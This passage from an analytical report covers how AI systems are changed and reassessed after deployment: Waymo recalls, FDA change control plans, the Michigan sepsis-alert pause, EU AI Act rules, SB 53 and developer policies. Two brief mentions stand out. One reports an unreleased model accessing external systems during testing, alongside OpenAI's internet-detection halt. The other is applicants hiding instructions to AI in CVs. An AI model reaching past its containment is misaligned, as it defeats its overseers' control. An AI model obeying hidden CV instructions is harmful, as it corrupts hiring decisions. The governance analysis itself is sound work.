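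The regulator's checks came afterwards and mostly examined Waymo's own evidence. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for the results of all relevant tests, the measures Waymo used to judge safety, every related software change since March 2020, video of each incident, and the exact software version in the car. The software versions could show whether the cars in the five November violations had the hotfix. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to reply. Failure to reply could cost it up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

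None of these documents mentions NHTSA testing a corrected car itself. After a recall, a company must send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, as the agency reminded Waymo in a later case in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). If incidents continue, NHTSA can open a recall query, as it did in November 2026. The most demanding test of the hotfix was therefore almost a year of driving on public roads.

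### The request to stop during school hours

In its letter of 20 November, the Austin district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Even if applied only on school days, this would have kept the cars off the road for about a quarter of the week. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating".

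In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company by citing its overall record, saying it had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. None of the school bus incidents had caused a collision. If the crash figure is right, there is a serious argument for keeping the cars running, because many passengers would otherwise travel with a human driver, and human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Cameras on Austin's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year.

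But we can learn very little about a rare situation from an average over millions of miles. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, and a fault makes the cars 100 times as dangerous on those miles. The overall injury rate would rise by only about 1%, so a company could have both an excellent record and a serious fault. The lack of collisions in two dozen violations is also weak evidence that passing a stopped bus is safe.

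A direct comparison at bus stops would be more useful. If Austin's violations were spread evenly over the school year, Waymo's 24 made up about 0.7% of the total during the period when they occurred. That is a good result if Waymo's cars were 2% of the traffic meeting stopped buses, and a bad one if they were 0.2%. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers improperly pass buses before it decided on the recall, but its report does not give the rates. NHTSA asked the company for the missing number, how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus.

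Even a favourable comparison with human drivers wouldn't fully answer the district's objection, because a driver with a clean record still has to stop for the next bus. Waymo's Vishay Nihalani accepted this when he told ABC News that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars also had to follow the rules, according to Good Morning America. A software fault also differs from a driver's lapse because the company knows about it and can describe when it occurs, and every car has the same fault.

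The district's demand was also flawed, because no test can guarantee that a car will never pass a stopped bus. Taken literally, it would have made the suspension endless. A better condition would have been a set number of encounters with stopped buses without a violation, with a safety driver supervising. Both sides argued mainly about whether the whole service should run, although the fault concerned only how the cars handled stopped buses. Waymo could have kept cars away from bus stops when buses were due. With 519 buses making many stops each, this might have closed much of the city every morning, but it would still have been less drastic than stopping everywhere for eight hours. Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars during school hours until the hotfix was ready.

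### Restricting the cars while engineers work on a fix

Waymo did restrict its cars when later faults appeared. On 20 April 2026 an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company began using changes to its maps and weather rules that same day to keep its cars off such roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The permanent fix was still in development when Waymo filed the report on 6 May.

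Restricting use, like restarting the Patriot, can work before engineers fully understand the fault, so it is usually quicker than a patch. It also gives them more time to test, because it reduces the hourly harm, h, in the earlier inequality. If h falls from 10 units to 1, the longest test worth running rises from three hours to 30. The harm from lost service also counts toward h, but it is normally smaller than the harm from stopping altogether, as a hospital does when it switches off a failing model.

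The restriction has to cover the conditions in which the fault occurs, and the company has to know when to lift it. Waymo's experience on freeways shows how hard it can be to know when to lift a restriction. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. The company stopped freeway driving and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles, after more than a dozen incidents in all (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*).

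The problem came back when the cars later returned to the freeways. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to overtake police who were slowing the traffic. Lifting a restriction changes the conditions a system operates in, just as an update can, so it calls for the same precautions. Waymo could have sent a few cars back first and set a number of incidents at which all of them would leave the freeways again, and any sensible limit would have been lower than eight in five weeks.

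California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It could act within two days of the 9 November incidents because it issues Waymo's permit and can add conditions to it. The Austin school district could only ask Waymo to stop, or threaten to sue. California's rules also let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area during an incident, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A similar power would help a school district, but many such zones in one city could make the service unworkable.

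Waymo then also paused freeway rides in its other markets. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists. At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over the closed lanes, although no permanent fix was available yet. The same day, it filed a second recall for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a fault it had already corrected.

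The California ban will last until Waymo shows the department that its corrections work, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo decided for itself that the school bus hotfix was good enough, and the regulator did not begin asking whether it had worked until the cars were already using it.

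## Medical AI: changes approved in advance

Waymo installed its school bus hotfix before answering the regulator's questions, but a company that sells medical AI in the United States usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait for a decision before releasing a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This process works poorly for software that its makers want to retrain regularly. The FDA therefore proposed an alternative in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

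Alternatively, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan lists future changes and how the company will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The FDA recommends a three-part plan in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and in its August 2025 reissue. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is, so a company that departs from its authorised plan may be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can act to seize it.

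### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. For each one, the company says whether people or software will carry it out, whether it will reach every device or only those at some hospitals, and how often to expect updates. A plan can cover a model that keeps learning by itself, though the FDA suggests setting clear boundaries on what such a model may change.

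The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change. It covers where new patient data will come from, how the company will keep test cases away from its developers, which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining. It sets the acceptance limits before anyone has seen the results. It also describes how updates will reach users and how the company will monitor the device afterwards.

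Testing must include regression tests of features the change was not meant to affect. The company also compares the new version with both the original device and the previous version. If it compared each update only with the previous version, and allowed each to lose up to 3 percentage points of accuracy, five updates could lose 15 points in total without failing a test.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect each other, and their combined effect. It therefore addresses the kind of combined effect that OpenAI suspected in its GPT-4o update of April 2025. But the device's manufacturer writes the assessment before the new versions exist, so it can include only the interactions that the manufacturer foresees.

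### Changes that fit a plan

A plan must keep the device within its intended use. Companies can typically include retraining for better accuracy, support for new equipment, and better performance for a particular group of patients. The FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices, including these four:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict a crisis before it begins |
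| Skin lesion software | Use on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a thermal camera, or directly by patients |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Finding more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

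The ventilator example is the strictest. The planned retraining was on the approved list, but the company could not use the reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer for each test case) it had promised. The company has to apply again because a different standard can raise a model's score even if the model is no better. The rule is sensible, although it also delays a company whose new standard is an improvement.

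Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too. A plan also does not allow "unrestricted model replacement" (*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, 2026), so a company could not rely on a general promise to install the newest model, as the Pentagon wants its vendors to do within 30 days. Minor changes that could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness never needed an application, and the company only has to record them.

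### An alarm, from retraining to release

The intensive-care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. The plan requires a statistically significant fall in false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of real crises that set off the alarm, may fall below the original device's level by no more than a fixed margin. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points.

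The company tests both versions on recordings of 1,000 crises that its developers have never seen. The old version catches 900. The new one catches 895, because it misses 25 that the old one caught and catches 20 that the old one missed. Sensitivity has fallen by 0.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1.8 points to a rise of about 0.8. Even the largest fall in that range is within the margin, so the new version passes this part of the test. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the company can update the instructions, tell users, record the change and release it.

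If the company had used only 200 crises and got the same proportions, the interval would have run from a fall of about 3.4 points to a rise of about 2.4. The new version would have failed, because the results could not rule out a loss of more than 3 points. A small sample makes this test harder to pass, which is useful because a company has a better chance of passing with a small sample when a test looks only for a statistically significant decline.

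A version that passes can still be worse for some patients, because the margin limits only the net loss. The 25 newly missed crises are negative flips, and if most of them involved children, the overall figure would not show it. The FDA therefore asks companies which high-risk groups they will test separately.

When a version fails, the company must record the failure and must not release the change. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the final guidance applies this rule only to an "unresolvable failure". If the company finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment, it may test again. Retesting is reasonable in that case, but repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. In the example, a version that had really lost 3 points would pass about 2.5% of the time with one attempt and about 5% with two independent attempts.

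### What users are told

The FDA wants a device's label to explain that the device uses machine learning, has an authorised plan and may perform differently after updates. After an update, the label should describe what changed, the data behind the change and the device's current performance. A public summary should list the planned changes, the test methods and the results each change must achieve.

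Other protections appear only as questions for the company to consider: whether users can decline an update, whether the company will rerun earlier patients' data and tell those patients if the new version gives a meaningfully different result, and whether there are criteria for a rollback. Without rollback criteria, a company could have no prepared way to withdraw an update, even if its process for releasing one is well tested.

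### How many devices have plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. They called this a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and said the barriers to using these plans had not been identified. One barrier may be that a company cannot obtain its first plan through a Special 510(k), an application meant for well-defined changes to its own device. According to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, many commenters on the draft objected to this.

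Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had plans, and that 15 of the 28 were radiology devices. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) found only 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025, which leaves 12 for all other years combined, fewer than the 15 reported for 2024 alone. The FDA's records may be partly responsible for the discrepancy, since its database and the devices' summaries disagreed about nine of the 34. In all three counts, most new devices have no plan.

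The public descriptions of these plans are uneven. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found 72% covered all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the assessment of effects and the way to notify users. The radiology review gave the descriptions an average score of 5 out of 8 and found no mention of continuous performance monitoring or of how much drift would trigger retraining. Both studies graded the public descriptions, and the full plans that the FDA reviews may be better.

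Among plans that explained how users would learn of a change, 70% used labels or instructions, 33% used a message in the software and 30% used direct messages to users. Many used more than one method. A doctor who uses a program every day may not reread its instructions, so a message on the screen seems much more likely to reach them.

### One update made under a plan

Very little evidence has been published on how devices perform after such updates. The most detailed example is Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. The original version used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses the original version instead.

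Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software detected, rose from 41.0% (34 patients) to 44.6% (37 patients). Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it cleared, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 points on either measure, and version 2 passed comfortably.

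The two versions disagreed about ten patients. The published totals imply that version 2 corrected eight of the old version's errors and made two new ones, so its negative flip rate was about 0.7%. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The study therefore gives good evidence that the update did no serious damage, but only weak evidence that it helped.

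A ten-point margin is generous for a device that finds only 41% of cases, because a drop that large would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find. The plan also required version 2 to meet the original device's minimum standards, which limits the danger. IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve, took part in the study, and the 300 patients were the same ones it had used to test version 1. Independent tests on new patients would be more convincing. The choice of patients can matter more than the update, since version 1 had a sensitivity of 67% on the company's development data.

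### Vague limits and weak monitoring

Foley & Lardner point out that the FDA allows some changes to a device's approved uses but does not explain which ones. The agency answers that it has to judge each device separately, since a change that is safe in one may be dangerous in another. This is a fair reason to keep numbers out of general guidance, but each plan should contain its own precise limits, and outsiders can check them only if the company publishes them. Companies may withhold trade secrets, but publishing an acceptance limit such as "no more than 3 points" reveals little to competitors.

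The criticism about monitoring is more serious. Researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* say that a lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", because the agency also receives reports it does not publish, but they call it a real problem that doctors cannot read these reports. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, makes a similar defence in its *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025), pointing out that AI devices already have to meet the rules on quality systems and on reporting harmful events.

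Those rules work best when somebody notices the harm. If a program misses a tumour that the doctor also misses, people may never connect the later diagnosis with a software update. The FDA recognises this gap and, in its guidance, asks companies how they will track wrong diagnoses that do not count as reportable events. A 2025 draft also discusses monitoring for drift in the data, according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

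Monitoring every device closely would be expensive. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, proposes concentrating monitoring on AI that is both unpredictable and capable of causing significant harm, and leaving the rest to the ordinary rules. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but a device can move from one group to the other when its patients change, so someone still has to watch for those moves.

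### The sepsis alarm that Michigan switched off

In spring 2020, the mix of hospital patients changed almost everywhere at once. The University of Michigan's hospital was using the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Nobody had updated the model, but nurses began to report that they were getting too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

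The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. The model had learned to associate fever with bacterial sepsis, but COVID-19 caused a distribution shift in which fever often came from the virus instead.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later measured the rise at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the week three weeks before each hospital's first case with the week three weeks after it:

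| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients and would alone raise the share of patients with alerts. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, false alarms or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures show how much work the alerts caused but not how many were wrong.

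A simple automatic check might have caught the problem sooner than the nurses' complaints did. Across the 24 hospitals, the weekly share had never exceeded 10% before the pandemic. It reached 11% in the second week after the first case, 15% in the third and 21% in the fourth. A warning set at 12% would have gone off in the third week, probably about a week before Michigan paused the alerts, though Michigan's own figures may have been different.

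### Could an advance plan have covered it?

Congress had not yet created these plans in 2020, and they cover a manufacturer's changes, not a hospital's decision to stop using a tool. A rollback would not have helped, because the software had not changed. But a plan like today's could have made a rise in alerts a trigger for retraining and allowed Epic to adjust the model for hospitals with many COVID-19 patients.

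Retraining would probably still have taken too long. In the first few weeks, hospitals knew the outcomes of few COVID-19 patients, so Epic would have had little data for training and even less for testing. Epic might also have needed a new reference standard to distinguish bacterial sepsis from severe COVID-19, which would have required a new application under the FDA's ventilator example. Advance approval works for changes that a company can describe and test beforehand, and nobody could have written a test for COVID-19 before the disease existed.

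A plan for stopping is easier to write because it doesn't require knowing the cause. The hospital could decide in advance what level of alerts requires a review, who can pause the model, what staff should do without it and what evidence would justify turning it back on. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, urge hospitals to set up procedures for monitoring and updating AI. Michigan already had a committee with the authority to act, so it could pause the alerts within weeks without waiting for Epic.

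### What switching it off cost

Patients kept developing sepsis while the alerts were off. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found presumed bacterial sepsis in 7.1% of stays at five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 onward. About 14.5% of those patients died. At first, 33.4% of patients with sepsis caused by COVID-19 died.

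A good warning system might have saved some of them. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combines 18 studies and finds that alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. If alerts caused that whole reduction, switching them off would lead to about 28 extra deaths per 1,000 patients with bacterial sepsis at the Massachusetts death rate. But the studies covered various alert systems in emergency departments, and hospitals that introduced alerts may also have improved their care in other ways.

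The harm at Michigan was probably much smaller, because the Epic model was poor even before the pandemic. A Michigan study of patients from 2018 and 2019 found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that only 12% of its alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for each real case. Many of the correct alerts may have come when doctors already suspected sepsis. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), the model's reported accuracy was 87%, but it fell to 53% when researchers used only information from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

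If the alerts had stayed on, nurses would have spent time on false alarms during a crisis and might have started to ignore every alert. Switching them off therefore looks like the right decision, but no one seems to have published a comparison of Michigan's sepsis deaths with and without the alerts. The hospital could have learned more by running the model without showing staff its scores, then checking which patients it would have identified. It might also have kept the alerts on in wards without COVID-19 patients, much as Waymo kept its cars off roads likely to flood.

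The decision would have been harder with a better model. In a study of another system, TREWS, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose doctors acted on an alert within three hours than among those whose alerts went unaddressed. Doctors may have responded faster to patients who were easier to treat, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference. Still, a hospital using TREWS would have had more reason to tolerate extra false alarms while it looked for a correction.

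Epic has since updated its model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the new version gave the first a higher score 82% to 92% of the time. But its performance varied considerably between institutions, and it still produced many false alarms. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients, which would also give the hospital a baseline for noticing the next change.

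## European and Californian law and company policy: when a changed model must be assessed again

The FDA's advance plans apply only to medical devices. The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to AI in recruitment, education, policing and other areas that the law classes as high-risk. A company that changes such a system enough must assess it again as a new system. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under separate European rules, a Californian law called SB 53, and their makers' own policies.

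### What counts as a substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. According to *Article 3*, the law firm Mishcon's copy of the Act's definitions, a later change can be a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

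Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, that is probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether only retraining the system on the past year's applications or adjusting the scoring weights on a settings page would count, although either change could alter how the system treats older applicants or women.

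A change to any layer of the system may require a new assessment. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should cover training on new human feedback, system prompts that unlock new abilities, reconfigured filters and changes to human oversight. The European Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

A new assessment may not be very burdensome. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company need not repeat tests on anything the change did not affect. A provider with automated tests might finish in days. But the provider also initially decides whether its change is substantial, so if it wrongly calls an update minor, it may release the update without anyone outside noticing.

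A customer who makes the substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Amendments passed in 2026 require the original provider to give the customer documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

### Changes planned at the first assessment

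Article 43(4) does not require reassessment of systems that continue to learn after release if the provider settled the changes in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", so a model that engineers retrain by hand every month may fall outside this exemption. The provider can still rely on the definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes planned in the first assessment.

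This resembles an FDA plan, but with less outside control, because the provider of a European recruitment system can write the plan and assess it alone. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that tests its system for every type of job at the start can extend it to more of them later without reassessment. If a provider writes only "periodic improvements", a regulator could reasonably reject its claim that it foresaw a particular change.

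### Duties that begin in 2027 and 2028

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The amendment did not postpone the articles on conformity assessment and emergencies, but providers have nothing to assess under those articles until the requirements apply.

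Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company sells one unit of a recruitment system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model in 2028 without meeting the new requirements, but a significant design change would require a full assessment. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

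The exemption spares companies from recertifying products that have not changed. But it also gives them a reason not to update an old system, even when the update would make it fairer or more accurate. The regulation does not define a "significant" design change, so a cautious company could delay a useful repair while its lawyers decide whether it would end the exemption.

### Emergencies and military use

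Article 46 of the Act lets a national regulator authorise a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons concerning public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. Since a substantially modified system counts as new, the exception should also cover an urgent update. The provider must still finish the assessment without undue delay, and the authorisation is temporary, whereas the Pentagon's emergency waiver has no such time limit.

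The exception mainly relaxes the procedure, because the regulator must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements. Other member states and the Commission then have 15 days to object. The article sets no deadline for the regulator's own decision, which matters more to a provider in a hurry than the 15-day period.

Police and civil protection authorities can put a system into service first and request authorisation during or after its use if there is an urgent public security need or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all its results. Discarding the results is a weak remedy if officers have already searched someone's home because of them.

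The exception would rarely help a company with a commercial emergency. A retailer whose applicants had learned to trick its ranking system would not qualify, but it could switch the system off and rank applicants by hand while the provider assessed a correction. For medical devices and other regulated products, only the emergency exceptions in their own product laws apply.

The Act also excludes systems sold or used, "with or without modification", exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Mishcon's *Article 2*. An EU country's army could therefore retrain a drone's recognition model every night without a conformity assessment under the Act. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes, but the Act's wording is broader and also covers a civilian model that an army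 adapts for purely military use. The exclusion would not cover police use of the same model for ordinary law enforcement.

### General-purpose models in Europe

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

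The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat any further training by a model's own provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. A new version of GPT-4o would therefore not count as a new model, but OpenAI's duties would continue through every update.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company does not know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A company that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission within two weeks.

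Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this limit. Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips for a week, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The total is

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 604,800 ≈ 2.4 × 10²³ operations

A third of 10²⁵ is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 14 times as much. Yet fine-tuning on about 6,000 programming answers that contained insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated subjects. The threshold is easy to apply and spares thousands of small businesses from a provider's duties, but the amount of computation used to change a model is a poor guide to the change's effect.

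Under the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, the need for a new assessment depends on a change's effects. A company that signs the code must update its safety report when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. More training, new tools or longer reasoning could each weaken that case enough to require an update. If the company made the change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and run lighter tests at points it sets in advance.

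The code lets a company do a lighter assessment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. The new model must not introduce a materially different way of causing harm, score higher on suitable tests of dangerous abilities, or differ in any other way likely to raise the risk. A lightly retrained version of the same model could often qualify. But the lighter tests can only catch a change they measure, and the code concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a modest increase in flattery could go unnoticed.

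### SB 53 in California

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so updates can take a model past that threshold. If training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and each update took another 3 × 10²⁴, the seventh update would bring the model under the law.

Under Californian law, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, such as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The developer does not need the state's permission to release the model.

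California's law leaves the definition of a substantial modification to large developers, who must explain in a published framework how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. This lets the rule adapt to new technology, and outsiders can criticise a definition that seems too narrow. But a developer that wants to avoid reports can choose a high threshold, and two companies could treat the same update differently and both comply.

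### What the companies' policies require

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's practices to the European and Californian rules. When OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May, it said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. That framework does not depend on the laws' compute thresholds, so it can also cover models below them.

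The developers revise these policies often, but their 2025 versions show three ways of setting a trigger:

| Policy | Trigger for a new assessment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, a major change in how an old one is deployed, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in ability | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
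| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance | Internal governance bodies |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic's six-month rule was the only one of these triggers that explicitly added small improvements together. A 2026 revision of the policy put more weight on regular risk reports.

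In all three companies, the people who approve a release work for the company that wants to release it. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy, explains that the EU code requires providers to assign four roles: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. Dividing responsibility this way makes it harder for one manager to approve an update alone. This division would help in an emergency only if the people in those roles were available at night and at weekends.

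OpenAI began moving its checks to an earlier stage in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability.

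OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company says it aspires to develop these documents into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. This approach suits a new model well, but editing the system prompt of a model already in public use does not move it to a new stage.

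The document also describes a way to halt models during research. Training runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI needed 24 hours to restore GPT-4o's earlier weights in 2025, but the two times are hard to compare because stopping a research job interrupts a few staff, whereas ChatGPT's users needed a working replacement.

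### Three changes under every rule

The table covers three hypothetical changes to a chatbot. The developer first rewords the system prompt overnight to make the chatbot friendlier, then fine-tunes the model for a week on users' ratings, and later tightens a filter in an emergency after someone discovers a way to extract weapons instructions. The first row instead covers equivalent changes to a recruitment system in 2028. The entries for SB 53 are based on the likeliest readings of an undefined term.

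| Rule | Prompt edit | Week of fine-tuning | Tighter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk system | Only if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Quite likely, unless planned | Possible, if it affects accuracy or fairness |
| EU, model changed by another company | No | No, below one third of compute | No |
| EU code of practice | Only if it undermines the case for accepting the risks | Same test, more likely to be met | Normally no |
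| SB 53 | Probably no | Depends on the developer's definition | Probably no |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Normally no | Only with an unexpected gain in ability | No |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Normally no | Counts towards six months | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Normally no | Only with a notable gain in ability | No |

The rules for general-purpose models would not normally delay the emergency filter, which is sensible because the existing fault could do serious harm. The same kind of change needs more care in a recruitment system. If applicants start hiding instructions to the AI in their CVs, the provider might block every file that contains hidden text. Some CVs contain hidden descriptions that help people who use screen readers, so the filter could reject disabled applicants more often.

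The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification makes no exception for changes meant to improve safety. Under the EU's general product guide, by contrast, a modification is substantial when it changes the nature of a hazard or increases risk. Draft guidance on the EU's cybersecurity law also focuses on new or increased risks. If the Commission took the same approach to the AI Act, a provider could install most protective filters quickly and would reassess the system only if a filter created a new problem, such as unfair rejections.

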